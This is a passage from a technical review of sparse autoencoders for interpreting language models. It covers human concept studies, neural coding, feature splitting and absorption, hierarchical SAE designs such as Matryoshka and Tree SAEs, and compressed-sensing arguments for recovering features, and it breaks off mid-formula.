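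A sparse description can also contain a dense property without giving it a unit of its own. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted dimensions such as food, alcoholic drinks and affection from 2.4 million word associations, in which people saw a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind. A weighted sum of these dimensions predicted the pleasantness ratings with a correlation of 0.84 and familiarity with a correlation of 0.59. An SAE might likewise spread pleasantness over hundreds of latents, each of them specific and rarely active. This matters for the recovery claim because someone who looked only at individual latents could conclude that the model had no pleasantness feature.

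Attribute lists show that people describe things briefly when left to themselves. Rosch proposed that category systems serve to give the most information for the least mental effort. If that is right, a short list of specific properties suits people as a description, however the knowledge behind it is structured. This supports the readability claim but is not evidence either way about whether a model's activations are sparse.

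### Forty-nine dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Zheng and colleagues inferred objects' properties from people's choices, so the results didn't depend on which properties people thought to mention. They showed online workers photographs of three objects and asked which was least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. For example, given a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, a person might group the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. The researchers collected about 1.45 million choices covering 1,854 objects.

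Their model gives every object a vector of values, none of them negative. The similarity Sᵢⱼ of objects i and j is the dot product of their vectors. The probability that people group i with j and leave out k is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for redness, and that a robin has the values (2, 0.5), a fox (2, 1) and a tomato (0, 2). The similarities are 4.5 for robin and fox, 2 for fox and tomato, and 1 for robin and tomato. The model predicts that people leave out the tomato 90 per cent of the time.

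The researchers fitted the model by finding vectors that made the actual choices probable, with an L1 penalty on the values. They began with 90 dimensions and kept the 49 that the penalty had not shrunk almost to zero. The median object had non-zero values on 14 of the 49. The model predicted 63.7 per cent of new choices, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The ceiling was 67.3 per cent because people disagree with one another. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported in the full study, *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, that people could also rate objects accurately along the dimensions.

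Zheng and colleagues' model does not establish that human concepts are sparse, because they added a sparsity penalty after McRae's attribute lists led them to expect sparse dimensions. They chose the penalty's strength by how well the model predicted held-out choices, which could in principle have exposed a bad assumption. But the strengths they report trying ran from 0.0070 to 0.0100, so they did not include a model without a penalty.

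The choices alone also could not have revealed the right axes, because the model's predictions depend only on dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. Here are the three objects before and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

| Object | Animal and red | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 2, 0.5 | 1.77, −1.06 |
| Fox | 2, 1 | 2.12, −0.71 |
| Tomato | 0, 2 | 1.41, 1.41 |

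The similarities are still 4.5, 2 and 1, so the predictions are identical, but the tomato no longer has a zero and neither axis has an obvious name. Any sparse code of this kind has dense equivalents that predict behaviour exactly as well. The ban on negative values and the L1 penalty determine which code the researchers find.

The result is still informative, because most sets of points in 49 dimensions cannot be rotated so that most coordinates become zero and none is negative. This model came within four percentage points of the ceiling, so a sparse description can capture people's choices with little loss. Together with people's success at rating objects along the dimensions, this is good evidence that sparse descriptions are readable. A stricter test would ask people to rate the same objects along rotated axes too. The result is much weaker evidence for a human version of the descriptive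 claim, since a good sparse description may exist even if the mind uses a different description.

The task also cannot detect a dense concept that applies equally to every object. Suppose we add a dimension for being a physical object and give all 1,854 objects the value 1. Every similarity rises by 1, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The dimension therefore doesn't improve the fit to the choices, and the penalty removes it.

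Some later work treats the sparse embedding as a measurement of the mind. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses it as the ground truth for human meaning. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) presents the L1 penalty as a way to ensure that the dimensions can be interpreted as the structure of human cognition. A language model that scores well against such an embedding has matched a description of people that was designed to be sparse.

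### How much the penalty matters

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that values in the two most important dimensions of the earlier model had a spike at zero and a wide spread above it, rather than the exponential distribution that an L1 penalty assumes. They therefore used a prior with two parts, one for values near zero and one for the rest. This let them control sparsity (whether a dimension is relevant to an object) separately from gradedness (how important it is to that object). Their method predicted choices at least as well as the L1 model and gave more consistent dimensions from one run to the next. This suggests that concepts of objects are graded where they apply. It is weaker evidence that they are sparse, because both priors favour zeros.

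Mahner and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty but still required values to be non-negative, which produces zeros by itself. If a cucumber and a trombone have similarity zero, every product in the sum that gives their similarity must be zero, because none can be negative. The two objects therefore cannot share an active dimension. In simulations with known dimensions, the method recovered them well when each item belonged to few of them and less well as they became diffuse and overlapping. If human dimensions were dense, this method too might fail to find them.

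Sparse codes have shown little advantage in accuracy over dense codes learned from text. In *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018), sparse codes matched human similarity ratings about as well as the dense vectors they were made from. Zheng and colleagues compared their 49 dimensions with dense 300-number word vectors. Both put 84.6 per cent of objects in the right one of 23 categories, and they predicted listed properties equally well. The sparse model did far better on the odd-one-out task, at 63.7 per cent against 49.3, but it had been trained on odd-one-out choices and the word vectors had not. Sparsity does seem to produce dimensions that people can name, as they also could when judging sparse word vectors.

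Extreme sparsity seems to lose information that people use. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared image networks with the same architecture, training images and random seeds. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's vectors for descriptions of the scene. A label is a code with one active entry, so the labels for dog and wolf are as different as the labels for dog and teapot. The networks trained on language-model vectors matched human similarity judgments better. The researchers caution that the label-trained networks may have done worse because training on labels is difficult.

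The recovery problem from the previous section also appears in human data, in the odd-one-out studies. Zheng and colleagues calculated that when two true dimensions have very similar values, replacing them with their sum divided by √2 hardly changes any similarity but lowers the L1 penalty by 29 per cent. The model therefore merges the two dimensions instead of recovering them separately. They considered this both a possible drawback and a possible benefit, since a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many that seem redundant.

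The number of dimensions also depends on the amount of data. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the count rose from 49 to 66 when the number of choices grew to about 4.7 million, although accuracy had already levelled off. The objects are also all concrete, and words such as "justice" or "although" may not yield the same kind of dimensions. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the study, Riesenhuber (2020) suggested extending the method to abstract concepts.

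### Comparing people with language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two AI models the odd-one-out task in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. Gemini Pro Vision saw the photographs, while GPT-3.5 read descriptions of them. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and fitted the same sparse model that others had used for people's choices. It predicted 56.7 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices, 63.4 per cent of Gemini's and 64.1 per cent of people's.

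They kept 66 dimensions for each AI model to match the human number, so neither the number nor the sparsity is a discovery about the models. The content of the dimensions is more informative. People and models shared dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black and several shapes, while the models had some narrower dimensions that people lacked, such as vegetables and headwear. Xu and colleagues likewise found that language models without sensory training match people less well on sensory and motor aspects of concepts. A sparse dictionary for such a model may therefore lack some concepts that readers expect, and the dictionary may not be at fault.

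Even so, a model's choices are a poor guide to its activations. Du and colleagues computed similarities from the choices and from the activations of two open models. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and at only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, whose choices were much closer to human judgments than its activations were. The descriptive claim is about activations, so finding 66 sparse dimensions in models' choices does little to support it.

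Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the classic typicality data of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the word vectors of more than 40 models. When they sorted each model's vectors into clusters, the clusters resembled human categories. The best layers averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also measured how close each item's vector lay to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird". In most models that generate text, this closeness correlated only weakly with human typicality ratings, at less than 0.15. The older model BERT reached 0.38.

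Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress their concepts more aggressively than people do, and so lose nuance. They supported this with a score that is the sum of the information needed to specify clusters and the spread of the vectors inside them. The models' clusters scored better than human categories. But their clustering method minimises that spread, and human categories did not arise that way, so the comparison is biased towards the models.

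The weak typicality result may also reflect where the researchers looked more than what the models have learned. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* compared people's similarity ratings with those of recent models. For items from the same category, the correlation was 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For items from different categories, it was 0.50 and 0.61. These models can reproduce fine distinctions within a category, so the information must be somewhere in their activations, even if the distance between two word vectors does not show it. Neither study addresses whether a few graded latents or many dense ones carry that information.

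Some evidence suggests that the dimensions people find readable are also the ones different networks share. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* decomposed 162 image models into non-negative dimensions. The half of each model's dimensions that recurred most in other models predicted human odd-one-out choices with 42 per cent accuracy, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. The shared dimensions were also easier for people to interpret. This gives a modest reason to hope that readable units are not just artefacts of the method, though all 162 decompositions assumed that dimensions are non-negative.

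### Sparse and distributed codes in the brain

Recordings from neurons avoid the rotation problem because a neuron is a physical unit, rather than one chosen by fitting a model. The best-known case for sparse concepts comes from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005), who recorded from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one neuron that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that fired to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells.

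Testing a cell with 80 pictures cannot show that it represents only one person. A cell that responds to one concept in 200 would respond to 50 of the 10,000 people, places and things a patient might know, yet 80 randomly chosen pictures would have about a 67 per cent chance of including none of them. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* adds that such neurons work in groups, so a face or a name activates part of a group and the rest then becomes active.

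Concept cells show that a brain can have units that are rarely active and that people can name. This makes the descriptive claim more plausible for language models but doesn't test it, because the evidence comes from the human temporal lobe. The labels people give these cells can also mislead. "Jennifer Aniston" was a fair summary of the pictures that made the cell fire, but not of everything that could make it fire.

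Other parts of the brain seem to encode faces very differently. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded 205 neurons from areas of two macaques' brains that respond mainly to faces. They generated 2,000 faces from 50 numbers each, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance. A typical neuron's firing rate rose steadily along one direction in this 50-dimensional space and hardly changed along directions at right angles to it. Two faces that looked quite different could therefore produce the same response in a neuron. The researchers could reconstruct the faces accurately from a linear readout of all the neurons.

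This code is graded and dense, because nearly every face has some position along every neuron's direction. A sparse dictionary trained only on such responses might produce a latent for each cluster of similar faces and fail to recover the simple linear scheme. But the result covers only one domain, faces. These areas respond much less to other things, so the brain as a whole could still use the face code sparsely, as Gärdenfors's domains would suggest. The 50 dimensions, like the 49 for objects, also depend on the researchers' choices, in this case how they built the faces.

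In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two of four objects in sequence and then had to either recognise the sequence or recall it. The twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to a particular combination of task features, for example to one object only when it came first and the task was recall.

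Such neurons make more distinctions available to a simple readout. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and suppose a later neuron must fire only when exactly one of them is 1. Thresholding a weighted sum of a and b cannot do this. But if another neuron fires only when both are 1, its activity is ab, and the sum a + b − 2ab gives the right answer. In the monkeys' task, a code that added up separate contributions from the first object, the second object and the task could vary along at most 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 dimensions. The recorded activity varied along more than 7, and the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they needed the extra dimensions to do the task.

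Mixed selectivity is evidence mainly against the idea that single neurons stand for single concepts, though it is often cited against sparse coding. Superposition, which assumes sparse features, also predicts neurons with mixed selectivity. The extra dimensions in the monkeys' neural activity are a more specific problem for the additive formula x = Σ zᵢaᵢ, because to fit them a dictionary needs separate directions for combinations such as "this object, first, in the recall task", in addition to those for the object, its position and the task.

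## Feature splitting and absorption in nested concepts

Many concepts nest inside broader ones. Every labrador is a dog, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S. The additive formula x = Σ zᵢaᵢ can represent this nesting by making the activation for a labrador the sum of a dog direction and a labrador direction. But a sparsity penalty applies to both latents, even though "labrador" already implies "dog". In SAEs trained with this penalty, the latent for the broad concept often disappears or fails to activate on some examples of the concept.

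### From one latent to several

Bricken and colleagues noticed the problem of feature splitting when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same one-layer model. A small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary split this latent into three: one for digits, one for letters, and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. The division between letters and digits followed the way the model's tokenizer cuts up base64 strings.

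Leask and colleagues (2025) later found that when they doubled the size of an SAE, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others represented concepts much like those of the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Someone who wants every token starting with either can use both latents. It is worse when a broad latent remains and looks right but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover.

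### The S latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the model's activations at each word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples that uses one weighted sum of the activation. They compared each probe with the SAE latent that most resembled it, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs matched the probes. Latents in the sparsest SAEs were rarely active on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one, while latents in the least sparse SAEs missed few but were often active on the wrong words.

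One SAE had a latent for words starting with S that reached an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe for S, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Setting this latent to zero made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S. When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

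The model was therefore still using its S feature on "short", but the SAE had moved that feature into its latent for the word. Chanin and colleagues called this "feature absorption".

To measure absorption, they counted tokens where the probe was right, all the latents for that letter were inactive, and some other latent pointing partly along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number the probe got right. It rose as dictionaries became larger or sparser, and absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and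 colleagues, 2025) used the same method and reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40.

### What absorption saves

Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose half of all dogs are labradors, and the activation is a + b for labradors and a for other dogs. An SAE with two latents can represent these activations in two ways.

| Directions of the two latents | Code for a labrador | Code for another dog | Average L0 | Average L1 |
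|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. Both penalties are lower for the dictionary in the second row, but its "dog" latent does not activate on labradors. Chanin and colleagues proved a similar result without fixing the length of the directions. In that case, the labrador latent can have the direction a + b and the value 1, which lowers the average L1 to 1.

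This is the same saving as in the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), except that the merged latent no longer requires a free slot in the dictionary. It replaces the pure labrador latent, which is never needed on its own because every labrador is a dog. Absorption can therefore happen even in a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the second row of the table. The features were linear and rarely active, so the descriptive claim was true by construction, but the SAE still failed to recover them.

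Looser nesting weakens absorption without removing it. When the parent's strength varied, its latent typically dropped from 1 to about 0.2 when the child was present, and to 0 if the parent was weaker than usual. When the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent still dropped to 0.67. A BatchTopK SAE also absorbed the parent, even though it has no L1 penalty, because using one fewer latent on one input means it can use another to help reconstruct something else.

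A strong enough penalty can also remove the children instead of the parent. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses when one latent for a whole family, such as fruit, gives a lower loss than separate latents for the children present, such as apple, banana and pear. Suppose every active latent adds λ to the loss and every child has a component of its own with length α. Using k latents for k children adds kλ. Using one family latent adds λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², which is a smaller total when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). For three children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. There is no such threshold when only one child is present, because a latent for that child adds no more than the family latent and leaves no error. A dog is usually of one breed, so the loss favours breed latents over a general dog latent.

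### Why optimal latents must switch off separately

Dorrell derived a general condition that explains both splitting and absorption. To see where it comes from, suppose we start with the separate latents a and b and tilt the labrador direction slightly, from b to b + 0.1a, rescaled to length 1. The labrador latent then supplies a tenth of the dog direction, so the dog latent can fall from 1 to 0.9 on labradors. The reconstruction is still exact, but the L1 total for a labrador falls from 2 to about 1.905. Further tilting lowers the total until the dog latent reaches zero on labradors and absorption is complete.

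The tilt works only because the dog latent is always active when the labrador latent is. Suppose b stood for barking instead. Seals also bark, and on a barking seal the tilted latent would add some of the dog direction by mistake. The dog latent would have to be negative to cancel it, which SAEs of this kind don't allow, so the error would remain in the reconstruction.

For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, Dorrell's condition requires that when one is off, the other's highest value be at least (1 − cos θ) times its average over all inputs. A labrador latent is always zero when the dog latent is off, so the condition can hold only if cos θ is 1, meaning the two directions are the same. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a parent and child with different directions.

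Splitting avoids the problem by giving every breed its own latent and dropping the general one for dogs. Absorption gives only some breeds their own latents and keeps one latent for all other dogs. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive categories, which can satisfy the condition.

Leaving labradors out of the dictionary also distorts the dog latent. Dorrell showed that an optimal dog latent must then include part of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. In the example above, the single direction that leaves the smallest squared error is proportional to a + 0.62b. This direction represents an average dog, so it depends on what fraction of the dogs in the training data are labradors.

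The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. It permits separate latents for the toy pair in which the child appeared alone 5 per cent of the time, but the trained SAE still partly absorbed the parent. It also describes ideal dictionary learning under L1 and does not account for the limits of a one-step encoder.

Dorrell tested the condition on a real SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, which gives about 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs violated the condition on OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset. When he applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, 22 pairs violated it at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responds to foreign phrases inside English text. On French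 Wikipedia it was active so often that a latent for words like "as" never fired without it, which made the two look like parent and child.

Passing this test is easier than the number of pairs suggests. A latent that is active on 1 per cent of tokens with a strength of 1 has an average activation of 0.01. If its direction is perpendicular to another latent's, it only has to reach 0.01 on one of about 65,000 tokens while the other is off. The test therefore detects little besides strict nesting. Still, GPT-2 very probably represents some nested concepts, and the objective would produce no nested pairs whether or not GPT-2 represents them.

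### What happens as the dictionary grows

L1 favours a single latent that points straight along the activation, so an optimal dictionary with enough latents would reconstruct every activation with one such latent. Dorrell showed that activations on the same ray from the decoder's offset b can share a latent. Activations closer to the offset than λ need none. When he trained 30 latents on two-dimensional points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

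Activations from a language model rarely fall on so few rays, so the L1 objective keeps rewarding finer latents as the dictionary grows. Nothing makes the splitting stop when the latents match the model's own features. However, real dictionaries are far from the limit, and some evidence suggests that parent latents return in very large ones.

### What splitting reveals about the model

If the model's activations for letters and digits in base64 text lay on the same ray, a sparse autoencoder would gain nothing by giving each its own latent. Splitting is therefore evidence that the activations point in different directions. It doesn't show that the model uses this difference, which might come only from the tokens.

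When an SAE splits a broad concept, the model may still represent that concept. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short", the model used the direction for the first letter S even though the S latent did not activate. Splitting also does not refute the descriptive claim, since the toy SAEs split and absorbed features that were sparse by design. It counts against the recovery claim, because the latents that researchers find depend on the size of the dictionary and on the penalty. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features", and that splitting made this less surprising.

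How much absorption harms readability depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who reads the active latents on a single input loses little when "labrador" appears without "dog". People similarly leave out the obvious when they list a thing's properties. But someone who uses one latent to search many inputs will miss cases without knowing it, because the examples that activate the latent most all look right. Chanin and colleagues cite detecting bias or deceptive behaviour as a use where such gaps would be serious.

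### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions, so the early latents have to reconstruct the activation well without the later ones, which favours general concepts.

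Suppose the dog latent is in the first group and the labrador latent comes later. If the dog latent is inactive on a labrador, the first reconstruction is missing all of a + b, and its error is 2. If the dog latent is active, only b is missing, and the error is 1. With an L1 penalty on the full code, absorption reduces the penalty by (2 − 1.41)λ = 0.59λ, which outweighs the extra error only if λ is greater than about 1.7.

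The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, both with an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training with five nested groups took about 50 per cent longer, but the Matryoshka SAE was better at isolating individual concepts, for example at removing gender information from a classifier of professions. A language model could predict where the Matryoshka SAE's latents would be active about as well as it could for the BatchTopK SAE. As the dictionary grew, the Matryoshka SAE improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

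These gains are large for a loss of two percentage points in reconstruction, but they don't show that the early latents are the model's own features. Suppose every dog is either a labrador or a poodle, in equal numbers, and the model represents labradors as a + b and poodles as a + c. A single early latent reconstructs them best with the direction a + b/2 + c/2, the average of the two. To complete the reconstruction, the later latents have to add (b − c)/2 for a labrador and (c − b)/2 for a poodle. Those directions are opposites, even though b and c are perpendicular.

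*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports a distortion of this kind. The researchers built a tree of 20 concepts in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negatively related directions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the nested loss does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful features.

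### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Costa and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. They based it on the idea that parent and child directions are perpendicular while siblings may overlap. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent has to explain something new.

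On the tree of 20 concepts, only the MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the relations among siblings, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. On four image models, it also explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Costa and colleagues presented the MP-SAE as a way to study the assumptions built into an encoder, not as a superior design, and warned that it may work poorly for flat or entangled concepts.

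However, the procedure does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains both a and (a + b)/√2, a labrador scores 1 on the first and 1.41 on the second. The encoder picks the merged latent, which fully reconstructs the input, so the dog latent does not activate. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that this happens in practice. On GPT-2 small, MP-SAEs gave the best reconstructions of the four designs they compared, but had significantly more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE, and their latents were also less interpretable. The success on synthetic data evidently did not carry over to the language model.

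### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues built the hierarchy into the SAE. In their Tree SAE, most latents have a parent and can be active only if that parent is. They combined this rule with a nested loss like that of Matryoshka SAEs, and during training they periodically moved inactive children to parents that needed more.

The rule prevents a labrador latent from being active while its parent is inactive, but it does not ensure that their meanings are related. A parent can satisfy the rule by being very weakly active, or by being active on nearly everything. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that had a child for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was faintly active on those words too. To confirm that a pair was genuine, they therefore also trained a probe for the child's concept and required both latents' directions to be among the five in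 the dictionary most similar to the probe's.

By this test, Tree SAEs contained many more genuine pairs than the other designs, which is partly to be expected because Cao and colleagues designed the training to produce such pairs. On other researchers' measures of absorption and splitting, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did much better than TopK. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either. Their main drawback was that many of their latents were never active.

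### Less sparsity or more structure

All of these designs keep sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE in the Gemma comparison had the same L0 as its rival, the Tree SAE used the TopK rule, and MP-SAEs limit the number of steps. They add an assumption about how latents relate to one another. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces this idea to tree-structured sparse coding, which predates SAEs and uses a penalty that depends on a hierarchy among the directions.

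An example with the on-or-off prior shows why this helps. Suppose dogs appear in 2 per cent of inputs and half of them are labradors. A prior that treats the two latents as independent gives a penalty of log 49, or 3.9, for "dog" and log 99, or 4.6, for "labrador", so the total for a labrador is 8.5. A single merged latent has a penalty of only 4.6. A prior that encodes the fact that labradors are dogs gives the pair its true probability of 1 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for no dog, so the penalty is log 98, which is also 4.6. Absorption then no longer reduces the penalty. The incentive to absorb came from the assumption of independence, and a prior can drop that assumption while still favouring few active latents.

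Existing remedies only approximate such a prior. A Tree SAE still counts parent and child as two of its allotted latents and relies on the nested loss to keep the parent active. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to objectives that treat each input separately, and adds a penalty for inconsistency across inputs. It reports less of both problems without worse reconstruction.

Organizing concepts in a single tree is also a strong assumption. The word "short" starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size, and none of these categories contains the others. A Tree SAE gives each latent only one parent, so a latent for "short" could still absorb the two categories that aren't its parent. A Matryoshka SAE avoids that restriction, but researchers must choose the sizes of its groups, and a broad concept left out of the early groups is less protected from absorption.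 The absorption rates don't measure how often this happens, because they come from tests on first letters, where researchers knew in advance which broad concept to look for.

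## The argument that stable sparse features exist

Splitting and absorption make an SAE's latents depend on its size and its penalty, which counts against the recovery claim. Peng and colleagues make the strongest case so far for the claim. They argue that a fixed set of features, which they call atomic features, would produce much of the same variation. A small SAE has room for only the most common features and a larger one has room for more, so their dictionaries would differ even if both learned features from the same set. They proved what SAEs should find if atomic features exist, then tested these predictions on SAEs with up to 131,072 latents.

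### Reading many features from a few numbers

The case rests on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list that is mostly zeros from a much shorter list of numbers. Suppose a layer has only four neurons, and feature number t has the direction (1, t, t², t³). An input with features 2 and 5, each at strength 1, then has the activation

(1, 2, 4, 8) + (1, 5, 25, 125) = (2, 7, 29, 133).

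No other combination of one or two features, at any strengths, gives these four numbers, however many features there are. If another combination did, subtracting one sum from the other would leave at most four directions that cancel to zero, and no four of these directions can cancel. In general, two different codes with at most k active features each always produce different activations, as long as no combination of up to 2k directions cancels.

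A real network could not rely on this arrangement, because features 99 and 100 have nearly parallel directions and a tiny error would swap them. Researchers therefore require the lower restricted isometry property, under which any combination of up to 2k directions must be at least a fixed fraction as long as its vector of coefficients. This is achievable when the number of neurons is proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the total number of features.

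Recovering the code from the activation then requires a search, such as finding the code with the lowest L1 norm among all those that reproduce the activation exactly. Garg and colleagues compared this with a linear readout, which needs roughly k² log m neurons. With ten active features (k) out of a million (m), and leaving out constant factors, the search needs about 115 neurons and the linear readout about 1,380. Adding an offset and a threshold to the linear readout, as an SAE's encoder does, hardly reduces the number of neurons it needs.

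Compressed sensing also assumes the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classical theorem about this harder problem. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents, and within each dictionary, different codes of this kind always produce different activations. If the data contain enough different combinations of active latents, the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

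The number of examples behind this guarantee is k times the square of the number of possible sets of active latents. That is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and more than 10¹⁶⁰ for 4,096 latents with 32 active. Fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 synthetic examples with 16 features, and the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

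*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends such results to cases where the number of features is unknown. But these theorems concern which dictionaries fit the data, and a trained SAE may not find those dictionaries. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs fully recover the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature. The tennis headline has half a dozen, which puts it well outside that limit.

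### A uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues postulate that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a set of M, with no negative strengths, and that the directions have the restricted isometry property. They then ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same activations equally well.

Earlier theorems compared dictionaries with the same size and the same limit on active features. A later theorem lets both vary. If the inputs cover every combination of K features, any other exact dictionary with the property must use more than K features on some input or have more than M directions. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some input.

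For example, let K be 1 and let the three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary with only the first two directions can still rebuild every activation, but an input with the third feature needs both of them, which is twice the original limit. In general, if a rival dictionary uses fewer than 2K features per input, each atomic direction can be paired with a different direction in the rival, so the rival cannot be smaller.

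The theorem's main weakness is its assumption about combinations of features. With 131,072 features and 128 active at once, there are about 10⁴³⁹ combinations, and most of them correspond to no text that anyone could write. Another weakness is that the theorem applies only to rival dictionaries with the restricted isometry property. If two latents can be active on the same input, this property covers combinations of up to four directions. A dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and a diagonal between them then lacks the property, because the three can cancel. The theorem therefore does not cover this dictionary, but an L1 penalty can favour it, as in the earlier example with the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3).

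### Why the commonest features should come first

A real SAE may have far fewer latents than the model has features, and it rebuilds activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m commonest. An SAE with m latents recovers every feature for which

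pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

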